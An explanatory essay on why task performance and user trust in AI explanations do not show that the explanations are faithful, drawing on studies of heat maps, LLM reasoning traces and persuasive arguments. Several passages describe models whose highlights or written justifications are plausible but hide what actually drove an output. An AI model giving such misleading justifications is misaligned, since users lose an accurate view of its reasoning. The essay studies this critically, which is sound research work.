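# Why task performance and user trust do not show that an explanation is faithful to a model

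## What a faithful explanation is, and what user studies measure

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain to people why a model produced a particular output. An explanation is any account offered of why it did. People need explanations because modern models, especially neural networks, compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can understand just by reading them. Researchers often judge explanations by whether people do a task better with them or trust the system more, but neither result shows whether the explanation is true of the model.

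A company might screen messages with a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a few classes. The model flags a message as offensive, the interface highlights four of its words in red, and a human moderator has to agree or overrule. This example is realistic. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes word-level explanations as a way to support reviewers' trust and borderline moderation decisions. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) ran an experiment with similar red highlights on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

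The four red words are a simple heat map, an explanation that marks parts of the input as more or less important to the output. Some methods for producing heat maps alter or delete words and record how much the model's score changes. Others use the model's internals to calculate how sensitive the score is to each word. Some models also compute their own importance weights as they run.

The company could instead give the moderator a rule list, a short series of if-then statements that imitates the classifier's decisions, such as "if the message contains a slur and addresses someone directly, flag it." It could also give a written justification ("this message insults a religious group"), which usually comes from a program that runs after the decision, and sometimes from a different model. Explanations produced after the output, including many heat maps, are called post-hoc. If a large language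 model does the flagging, it may generate a page of text before its verdict. This text is called a reasoning trace, and people often read it as the model's reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead of the trace itself.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. It is *plausible* if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many authors confused the two or never said which one they were testing. They thought this confusion was dangerous. For example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how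 the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge who sees only the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an invented example of a plausible explanation that is not faithful. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. A model wrongly classifies the review as negative. The model has two parts: a selector, which picks words to highlight, and a predictor, which classifies the review from those words alone. Its developers trained the selector to pick the words that people would pick. If "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in the training data, the selector can infer a negative label from "Iran" but highlight only "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" then changes the classification to positive. A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted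 will find the explanation plausible but will not learn that "Iran" led to the classification. The highlight still counts as faithful by a narrow standard common in the literature, because the predictor received no other word. But it does not faithfully explain the whole model, which is what the reader takes it to explain.

The same two-part design can produce the opposite case. The selector might highlight commas in negative reviews and full stops in positive ones, and the predictor might learn to classify reviews by which mark is highlighted. The final classification would then depend on the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would look like a malfunction. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, and they checked whether it could occur in real systems. They trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from the positions of its highlights, with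 the words removed. On news stories in four topics, the classifier was right 35 to 42 percent of the time across three highlighting systems, compared with 25 percent by chance. The positions therefore carry information about the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this does not show whether the systems use it.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Under a yes-or-no standard, where one counterexample is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. The highlights on the moderator's screen might match the model's behavior closely on short messages built around a slur, and poorly on sarcasm.

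The moderator can compare the highlights with their own reading of the message, but this only tests whether the highlights are plausible. To judge whether those four words influenced the model, the moderator would already have to know what influenced it, and would then have no use for the highlights.

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five people forty posts, each with a hate-speech model's label and highlights, and asked them to score faithfulness from 1 to 5. The instructions suggested considering whether the prediction would change if the highlighted words were removed. But the five saw only the post, the label and the highlights, so they had to guess. On a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, three of them gave a 4, one a 3 and one a 2. On another post, four of the five gave a 5. Those four agreed about what seemed likely, and they could have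 done so even if the model had ignored every highlighted word.

This argument applies only to inspection. A moderator who deletes the four words and resubmits the message is testing the model rather than inspecting an explanation. Partial knowledge of the model also helps, because someone who knows that the classifier never receives the sender's name can reject an explanation that cites it.

### What a user study records

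A user study shows people explanations and measures the effects. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with such studies and grouped their measurements into trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of person and machine. One of these can rise while another falls.

*Task utility* is how much an explanation improves people's performance at a task. The most obvious measure of performance is accuracy, which a study can test by giving one group of moderators the flags with highlights and another group the flags alone, then counting correct decisions. Carton and colleagues recruited 480 people online, 80 to a group, to predict what share of other readers would find a comment toxic. They chose comments on which their model erred often, so that nobody could score well by just agreeing with it. Among people who saw the model's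 prediction, accuracy was 52.5 percent without highlights and 52.4 percent with them, but time per comment fell from 11.9 seconds to about 10. Whether the highlights had any utility therefore depends on whether the goal is accuracy or speed.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistakes people make. Among participants who saw no prediction, highlights lowered the false alarm rate from 17.9 to 13.3 percent but raised the rate of missed toxic comments from 27.6 to 35.3 percent, probably because people read the words highlighted in red and skimmed the rest.

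Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested tagged posts with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. The tags marked phrases within a post, for instance as the target of an attack or as a dehumanizing comparison. They saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent, without reducing accuracy, and 84 percent of the moderators preferred them to the alternatives. The tags came from human annotations in a research dataset, because the best available model made too many errors. The study could therefore measure task utility and satisfaction even though there was no model for the tags to be faithful to.

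Satisfaction is whether people say they like an explanation, find it helpful, or feel they understand the system better. Palod and colleagues collected ratings of this kind for exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that the language model DeepSeek R1 had answered. They had a second model, DeepSeek V3, write an argument for each answer. Participants saw either that argument or R1's own reasoning trace, among other conditions, and said whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the argument helpful 83.0 percent of the time and the trace 56.5 percent. The trace may not have been faithful, but the text that participants more often found helpful for understanding R1 came from a model that had not solved the problem.

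*Self-reported trust* is how much confidence people say they have in a system, usually on a rating scale. Some studies use an established questionnaire, and others ask for agreement with a single sentence such as "I trust the system's recommendation". *Reliance* is whether people accept or reject the system's answers. A moderator may rate the classifier highly and still often overrule it, so one measure cannot replace the other. Neither shows that the trust is warranted, meaning that people trust the system because it really has the property they trust it for.

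Reliance is informative only when the researcher separates right answers from wrong ones. Rong and colleagues describe frequent agreement with wrong outputs as overtrust and infrequent agreement with correct ones as undertrust, and a single agreement rate mixes the two. The exam study shows how much can disappear. Half of the AI's answers in it were wrong, and participants had to say which:

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
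|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People were equally accurate with the trace and with the two-sided arguments, but their judgments differed. With the trace, they accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones as before. With arguments on both sides, they also rejected more of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but in this table that describes the one-sided arguments better than the traces. With 25 people in each group, each acceptance rate is based on roughly a hundred judgments, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

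The researcher can also measure simulatability, which is how well people can tell what a model did. To test this, the researcher hides the classifier's output, shows the moderator the message and the explanation, and asks what the classifier did. The correct answer is what the classifier actually did, even if it made a mistake. Simulatability is different from people's sense that they understand the model. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally raised people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

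### How user studies became the customary test

Researchers can score a classifier against known labels, but they have no such labels for whether an explanation is good. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Under that definition, the natural way to measure interpretability is to test it with people. The paper criticized researchers for doing this casually, or for declaring some class of models interpretable and building on that assumption. It divided evaluations into three kinds to make them more systematic.

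Application-grounded evaluation uses real users on a real task. For a system meant to help doctors diagnose patients, a study would have doctors diagnose patients with it. The idea comes from human-computer interaction, where researchers routinely test a system on the job it was built for. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended using explanations that people write for one another as a baseline. The Snapchat experiment comes close to this kind of evaluation, though about half of its moderators said the posts differed from their usual work.

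Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people on simplified tasks, which is cheaper and allows larger samples. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what change to an input would change the output. The Wikipedia experiment is an example. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once studies with people had validated the proxy, so it also relied on users indirectly.

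The division sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do, not by the property they measure. Asking people to choose the better of two explanations measures plausibility, asking them to predict the model's output involves the model's behavior, and counting an explanation's features measures brevity. A later survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), treats human-grounded evaluations as measuring usefulness and functionally-grounded ones as measuring accuracy about the model, but the 2017 text does not support so neat a split.

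Researchers treat user studies as the proper test of an explanation but seldom run them. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability and found 128 with some form of human study, or 0.7 percent. The keyword search probably included many papers that propose no explanation to test, so the share among papers that do propose one is likely higher.

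Doshi-Velez and Kim summarized the reasoning behind application-based tests as the idea that a useful system "must be somehow interpretable". They also held that good performance on the real task is strong evidence that a system achieves the objective it was built for. For example, a tool meant to make moderators faster passes that test if moderators get faster. Jacovi and Goldberg reject the further inference that the tool's explanations are faithful, because people will do better whenever convincing explanations happen to accompany correct answers.

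## Why better performance does not show faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg direct their argument at tools that advise a person who makes the final decision. Designers add explanations to such tools so that the user can better judge whether the system's answer is likely to be right, and they usually measure success by how well the user does the task. Jacovi and Goldberg mention trivia questions as an example, where a player sees a model's guess along with an explanation of it. They state their argument in a few sentences. Set out in full, it has three premises:

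1. In these tasks, people do well by accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.
2. People accept an answer more readily when its explanation is convincing.
3. Explanations can be more convincing beside right answers than beside wrong ones without describing how the model reached any of them.

If all three are true, people can perform better with unfaithful explanations, so better performance does not show that an explanation is faithful.

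The first premise describes the task. The second is a claim about psychology that only has to hold as a tendency. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Jacovi and Goldberg support with an invented heat map. Suppose a program highlights parts of a text that a model has classified. It marks random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when the model is right, and random punctuation when the model is wrong. A moderator who sees "vermin" and "country" in red will probably think the classifier had a reason to flag the message, while one who sees two commas and a full stop in red will suspect a malfunction and overrule the classifier. Moderators who react this way will make more correct decisions than they would without the highlights. But the program picked the words at random, so they match what influenced the classifier only by luck.

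Jacovi and Goldberg stipulate that the program has access to whether each of the model's answers is right. It could therefore print "right" or "wrong" beside each answer. Users would do even better with those labels, and nobody would mistake them for a description of the model's computation. The heat map gives the same signal in a format that people read as a description, so it helps users judge whether an answer is correct without showing why the model gave it. Real explanation tools lack this information, but their explanations can still give a weaker signal of correctness without anyone intending it, for example if a model that misreads a text also tends to produce a garbled explanation.

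An invented case is enough to support the third premise, which only concerns what can happen. It does not show how often real explanations help people in this way.

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warned that testing explanations on people could favor persuasive explanations over descriptive ones. Descriptive explanations match the model as closely as their format allows, while persuasive ones give up some of that match to suit the user. For example, a researcher might approximate a complex model with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. A tree 40 levels deep may match the model well but be impossible to take in, and cutting it to ten levels makes it easier to read but less accurate. Herman proposed separating the step of building a descriptive explanation from the step of adapting it to users, so that researchers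 could check the full tree against the model before simplifying it.

Herman worried that people understand and trust a model more when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score well in a user study because it resembles the users' mistaken picture of the model. Publication makes the problem worse, because researchers publish the methods that score well and others imitate them. Over the years, a field could drift toward persuasive explanations without anyone choosing to deceive. Herman raised this as a risk but did not test it. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies to a single study, even one that measures whether users make correct decisions instead of what they think of the explanation.

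### How acceptance turns into accuracy

In fact, people can get more answers right just by liking an explanation, and a short formula shows when. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the user accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then:

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The first term counts right answers that the user accepts, and the second counts wrong answers that the user rejects. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis of AI-assisted decisions on the same sum.

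The formula covers yes-or-no decisions, in which rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. A message is either offensive or not, so a moderator who correctly overrules the classifier has also classified the message correctly. With ten possible answers, someone who rejects a wrong one still has to find the right one, and the formula would overstate their accuracy. It does apply when the question is simply whether the AI is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, set a task of this kind, in which people saw an image with a classifier's label and said whether the label was accurate. (A heat map made without consulting the classifier served them about as well as one computed from it.)

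The table applies the formula to four invented cases, first with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and then with one that is right half the time.

| What the user sees | *a* | *b* | Accuracy at *p* = 0.8 | Accuracy at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| A merely persuasive explanation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| The random heat map | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
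| A faithful but odd-looking explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without an explanation, the user accepts 60 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones. If 80 percent of the model's answers are right (*p* = 0.8), the user accepts a right answer in 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of cases and rejects a wrong one in 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the user decides correctly in 0.56 of cases.

A merely persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 90 percent, again for both right and wrong answers. The user is no better at telling them apart, but accuracy rises by 18 points because the user agrees more often with a system that is usually right.

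When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula simplifies to (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*a*, so the effect of persuasion depends on 2*p* − 1. At *p* = 0.8 this is 0.6, so each ten-point rise in acceptance adds six points of accuracy. At *p* = 0.5 it is zero, and persuasion doesn't change accuracy, because the user accepts one more wrong answer for every additional right one. Below 0.5, persuasion lowers accuracy. If the AI were right only 30 percent of the time, the same rise in acceptance would lower accuracy from 0.46 to 0.34. Schoeffer and colleagues state more generally that if a system does better than chance and people cannot tell its right advice from its wrong advice, their expected accuracy rises linearly with how often they accept it.

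Jacovi and Goldberg therefore understate their case. They attribute better performance to a correlation between how convincing the explanations are and how often the model is right. But persuasion alone can improve performance without that correlation, as in the second row, where the explanation is equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg also write that any degree of correlation will improve performance, which is slightly too strong. Suppose an explanation makes people warier in general, so that they accept 50 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. They distinguish right from wrong answers better than people without an explanation, who accept 60 percent of each. But if the system is right 80 percent of the time (*p* = 0.8), their accuracy is 54 percent, compared with 56 percent without the explanation, because they reject too many right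 answers. This doesn't affect Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion, which only requires that some unfaithful explanations improve performance.

People who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones can at best be persuaded to accept all of them, which would match the AI's own score of 0.80 here. When people with an explanation outperform the AI working alone, something other than persuasion must be helping them, although it may be their own knowledge of the subject. Even this stricter standard does not establish faithfulness, because people shown the random heat map meet it with a score of 0.86.

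The last row of the table shows a faithful explanation that makes people do worse. Jacovi and Goldberg note that Trojan explanations, such as highlighted commas that a classifier relies on, can make users lose trust in a reasonable decision. The user in this row accepts half of all answers and is right half the time, whatever the AI's accuracy. At *p* = 0.8, a researcher who ranked the four rows by accuracy would put the only faithful explanation last, below no explanation at all. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision rather than be persuaded of it, and they do not conclude that designers should make explanations more plausible.

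Accuracy depends on *p*, so the mix of questions a researcher chooses can decide which explanation looks better. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so persuasion alone could not have raised accuracy. Participants were slightly more accurate with the two-sided arguments than with the one-sided argument. If 80 percent of the answers had been right, and participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the formula gives 67.6 percent accuracy for the one-sided argument and 64.8 percent for the two-sided arguments. The ranking would reverse even though the texts would be just as faithful as before. This calculation holds acceptance rates fixed, but people may accept more answers when they notice that a system is reliable.

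Groups with equal accuracy can also differ in behavior much more than those in the exam study did. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations added to an AI that is correct 70 percent of the time. Without an explanation, users accept half of its answers at random and score 50 percent. With the first explanation, they accept only 30 percent of its answers, all of them correct, and so reject every wrong one. With the second, they accept 90 percent, including every wrong answer, and reject only correct ones. Both groups score 60 percent.

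### Replacing the model

Another argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming anything about how people react to explanations. Participants in a user study receive a set of items, the model's outputs on them, and the explanations, but no other information about the model.

Suppose the researcher replaces the model with one that works differently but gives the same outputs on the study's items, and keeps the same explanations. Participants would see the same screens, so their scores would not change. But the explanations may describe how the first model works and not how the second does. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether the explanations are faithful.

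For example, suppose a study uses 40 flagged messages, each containing both a slur and the name of a religious group, and the highlights mark the slur. One classifier flags these messages because of the slur, and another because of the group's name. Moderators would perform equally well with either, but the highlights are faithful only to the first. If the company used the second classifier, it would flag people politely discussing their religion.

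Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction when they compare computer programs with minds. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) attributes it to Pylyshyn, who called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs. To be strongly equivalent, they must also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. The replacement argument requires even less than weak equivalence, because the two models only have to agree on the items in the study.

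Trained networks can give the same answers but differ internally. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 small networks trained separately to track whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones so far. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. The researchers then overwrote the activity of selected internal units with activity from a different sequence, to find the smallest set of units that carried the answer. The size of that set differed between networks, so an explanation that correctly located the answer in a few units of one network could be wrong about another.

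He and colleagues also constructed two systems for which they could prove this exactly. One contains feedback loops and the other is a simple chain, but for any given input both produce the same outputs with the same probabilities after a fixed delay. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output at that delay gets no evidence about which system it is, however many trials they run. Also recording a single internal unit would give odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is after about 17 trials. Similarly, if researchers run a user study without examining the model's internals, adding participants teaches them more about the participants but not about the model.

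Some explanations are themselves models that imitate the original model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a simple imitation could reproduce most of a model's predictions by predicting that people will be arrested because they are black. Rudin thinks this may have misled the news organization ProPublica, which built a simple model of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Someone could predict COMPAS scores fairly well with ProPublica's model and still be wrong about what COMPAS uses.

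One could resist the replacement argument by denying that two models can agree in their outputs and differ in how they work. Jacovi and Goldberg found this idea behind several existing tests of faithfulness and named it the model assumption, though they did not endorse it. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Even if this were true of models that agree on every possible input, it would not apply to a user study with 40 messages, because two models can easily agree on those messages and disagree elsewhere. The networks that He and colleagues built also count against the claim about every possible input. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) want researchers to judge explanations partly by whether people can act on them. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, they point out a problem in the other direction, that the same language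 model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs.

The replacement argument also holds if faithfulness depends only on a model's behavior. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior for a particular input, and argues that this definition leaves important choices open. If only behavior counts, an explanation might be equally faithful to any two models that agree on every possible input, however differently they work inside. But the second model in the replacement argument can behave differently on inputs that the study did not include. If someone deletes the slur from a message, for example, the first classifier stops flagging it and the second does not. The criteria analyzed in the paper depend on such comparisons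 between an original input and an altered one, but participants who only accept or reject the original outputs never see the altered inputs.

This example keeps the old explanations after replacing the model. A good method would produce new ones that highlight the religious group, and the scores might then change, depending on how people reacted to the new highlights. Moderators who think that a group's name is a poor reason to flag a message would overrule the classifier more often. Since every flag in this example might be right, their accuracy could fall even though the method had been faithful to both models. Scores and faithfulness can therefore change independently.

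### Whether a gain is still weak evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument supports the claim that user performance can improve without faithfulness, but not their stronger conclusion that performance is "unrelated to faithfulness". A gain in performance is still some evidence of faithfulness if faithful explanations produce gains more often than unfaithful ones, just as a cough is some evidence of pneumonia if people who have it cough more often than people who don't.

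The replacement argument does not rule out this possibility, because it assumes that the explanations stay the same. In practice, faithful and unfaithful explanations often look different. In the film-review example, a reader who saw "Iran" highlighted could have rejected the classification, whereas highlighting "disappointed" hid the mistake. If this happens often, faithful explanations will improve performance more often than unfaithful ones.

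Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such a difference would be worth. To apply it, treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter by asking whether the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Suppose that, before the study, the probability that it is faithful enough is 0.3. Suppose also that faithful explanations improve performance 60 percent of the time and unfaithful ones 50 percent of the time. The study then finds an improvement:

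probability of faithfulness after a gain = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.53 ≈ 0.34

The probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.34. On these assumptions "unrelated" is too strong, but it would be much less accurate to say that the study had shown the explanation to be faithful. The prior of 0.3 hardly affects this conclusion, because any ratio as close to one as 0.6 to 0.5 will leave the probability roughly where it started.

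Repeating the study, like enlarging its sample, would make it more certain that the explanation improves performance but would do little to show why. If the first gain came from persuasion, the same persuasive explanation would probably produce gains in later studies too. Five gains in a row would raise the probability to 0.52 if each counted as a separate piece of evidence with the same ratio, but this likely dependence between the studies makes the evidence weaker.

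The ratio may also not be above one. If faithful explanations often look odd, they may improve performance less often than unfaithful ones, and a gain would then count against faithfulness. If the two chances were swapped, the same result would lower the probability of faithfulness from 0.30 to 0.26. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Across six heat-map methods tested on 1,150 people, an automatic faithfulness score predicted usefulness poorly, and the two may even have been negatively related. The study measured usefulness by how well people learned to predict the classifier, which should depend more on faithfulness than judging whether an answer is right does. However, six methods are few, and the automatic score is itself a doubtful measure of faithfulness, so the direction of the relationship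 remains uncertain.

A study provides stronger evidence if its design makes people unlikely to perform better unless the explanation is faithful. The simplest step is to make half of the AI's answers wrong, so that merely persuading people to accept more answers does not improve their performance, and to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Researchers can also show the model's confidence score to everyone, including people who get no explanation, as Nguyen and colleagues did. An explanation that only signals the model's confidence then adds less. Researchers can also give another comparison group explanations made without the model. Colin and colleagues used maps that marked the visually striking parts of each image, to check that explanations did not help merely by making people pay more attention.

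The random heat map could still pass these tests, because Jacovi and Goldberg stipulated that it tracks whether the answer is right. Users would still reach 0.80 with it when half of the answers were wrong. A researcher could detect this by moving the highlights to other words or marks of the same kind, from content words to other content words and from punctuation to other punctuation. If people did just as well with the new highlights, their gain could not have depended on the particular words the original map marked.

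If they did worse, the choice of highlighted words mattered, but perhaps only because those words helped people judge the message for themselves. Red marks on a slur can help a moderator who would otherwise have missed it, even if the classifier ignored the slur. This can happen in any task where people judge the world rather than the model. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people about the model instead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. For example, a moderator would see the highlighted slur and predict whether the classifier would still flag the message without it. Knowing that the message is offensive would help less with this task.

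Faithful explanations may also fail this harder test fairly often, because people can misread them. Suppose faithful explanations produce a gain 40 percent of the time and unfaithful ones 10 percent of the time. A gain would then raise the probability that an explanation is faithful from 0.30 to 0.63.

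## Why convincing explanations tend to accompany correct answers

Jacovi and Goldberg's random heat map relied on an answer key, so their argument matters in practice only if, even without one, real explanations are more convincing when the answer is right. They often are, because people can check some explanations against the question, language models' explanations contain more visible mistakes when the answer is wrong, and an explanation's wording can reveal the model's uncertainty. All of this can happen whether or not the explanation describes how the model reached its output. Training models for human approval also makes their explanations more convincing, but it can do this for wrong answers too, which weakens the correlation between convincing explanations and correct answers.

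### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. In its main example, an AI answers whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and draws the path as its explanation. Following the drawn path to see whether it crosses a wall is easier than finding a path, which can require exploring every dead end.

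Suppose an AI says that a maze has a solution and draws a line through the maze as its explanation. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, it proves that the maze has a solution. If the line crosses a wall, the maze may still have a solution, but the user has a reason to keep looking. Explanations like this are more convincing when the answer is right because the line is evidence about the maze. The line does not show how the AI reached its answer. The AI might have searched from the entrance, worked backwards from the exit, or guessed "yes" and looked for a path afterwards.

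A small change to the question can remove this benefit. If the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, drawing a path to one of them doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would.

Highlighted text varies in the same way. In a trusted article about Einstein, a highlighted sentence giving his birthplace settles where he was born. Highlighted praise for the special effects in a film review doesn't show whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may later call the film terrible. The moderator's four red words are closer to the film review example, since whether a message is offensive usually depends on the rest of it.

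Fok and Weld searched 29 decision tasks from earlier studies for cases where people with explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They found five clear cases, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. In 21 other tasks, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and people with explanations did not outperform both. They did in the remaining three tasks, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification themselves, after the results were public, and four of the five successes involved answering questions, so the kind of task may explain part of the pattern. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which clickable sources made people rely more on a language model's right answers and less on its wrong ones.

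Fok and Weld consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" for a single decision. They point out that people often solve a problem by quick intuition and work out a justification afterwards. Someone else can use that justification to check whether the answer is right, even though it does not describe how the solver found the answer.

### Visible errors in explanations of wrong answers

A valid argument from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion. So if a language model writes out a complete argument for a wrong answer, the argument must contain a mistake, while an argument for a right answer need not.

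Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, measured this in GPT-3 and three other language models. They called an explanation factual if it agreed with the text the model had to answer from. In one example, the text gave the length of one manga series as 24 volumes and another as 64. Asked about the first, the model explained that the series had 64 volumes and answered 64.

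On a set of difficult questions, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, gave either a factual explanation with a right answer or a nonfactual explanation with a wrong answer 80.0 percent of the time. On a simpler artificial set, factuality and correctness matched in this way 89.6 percent of the time when the model explained after answering and 66.5 percent when it explained first. All four models showed a closer match on the artificial set when they explained after answering. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, so the correlation did not depend on the explanation being the reasoning that produced the answer.

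Ye and Durrett used the correlation to improve InstructGPT's accuracy on artificial questions. Their program went through the model's five most likely answers to each question and chose the first with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4 to 74.8 percent, although the program had no information about how the model had reached its answers.

Much newer models show the same pattern. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard physics questions. All 83 solutions with wrong answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 24 of the 154 with right answers. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of AI models examined another model's solutions to mathematics competition problems. The panel found an average of 4.86 defects in solutions with wrong answers and 0.99 in those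 with right answers. For fatal defects, the averages were 2.31 and 0.17. Longer solutions have more room for defects, which may account for some of this difference.

Errors in an explanation can warn users only if they notice them, and even experts struggle to do so in hard subjects. When Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators judge the same physics solutions in a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on which step contained the first one. Eight AI models then looked for errors without being given the right answer. Their average score was 0.637, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.796 when they were given the right answer, mainly because they could then identify solutions with wrong conclusions. They became no better at finding errors in solutions that reached the right answer.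 Most users don't have the right answer either, since people who already know it have little need to ask an AI.

Visible errors in a reasoning trace can also lead a reader to reject a correct answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models did not use most of the errors in their traces to derive the final answer. For example, a model might write a molecule's formula incorrectly and still choose the right option in a multiple-choice question.

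*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people use such clues. Participants judged whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Their accuracy was 59 percent without help, 74 percent with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, and 73 percent with ten passages from Wikipedia. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78 percent of the claims. The table shows how often participants reached the same verdict as ChatGPT, including participants who never saw its verdict.

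| What participants saw | Same verdict when ChatGPT was right | Same verdict when ChatGPT was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 29 points |

The explanations more than doubled the difference, so they helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But they also led people to accept more wrong verdicts. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who saw its explanation were right 35 percent of the time, against 49 percent for people with no help. The passages helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones better than the explanations did, and overall accuracy was similar only because ChatGPT was usually right. If it had been right half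 the time, the same rates would give 66.5 percent accuracy with the passages and 61 percent with the explanations. The figures for wrong verdicts are rough, because each group had only 16 people, who each saw about four wrong verdicts.

When people correctly rejected an explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant said the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also found that inconsistencies made people less likely to accept wrong answers. When there was no obvious contradiction, Si and colleagues' participants often trusted explanations that quoted Wikipedia, even when the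 quotations were wrong.

### Signs of the model's confidence

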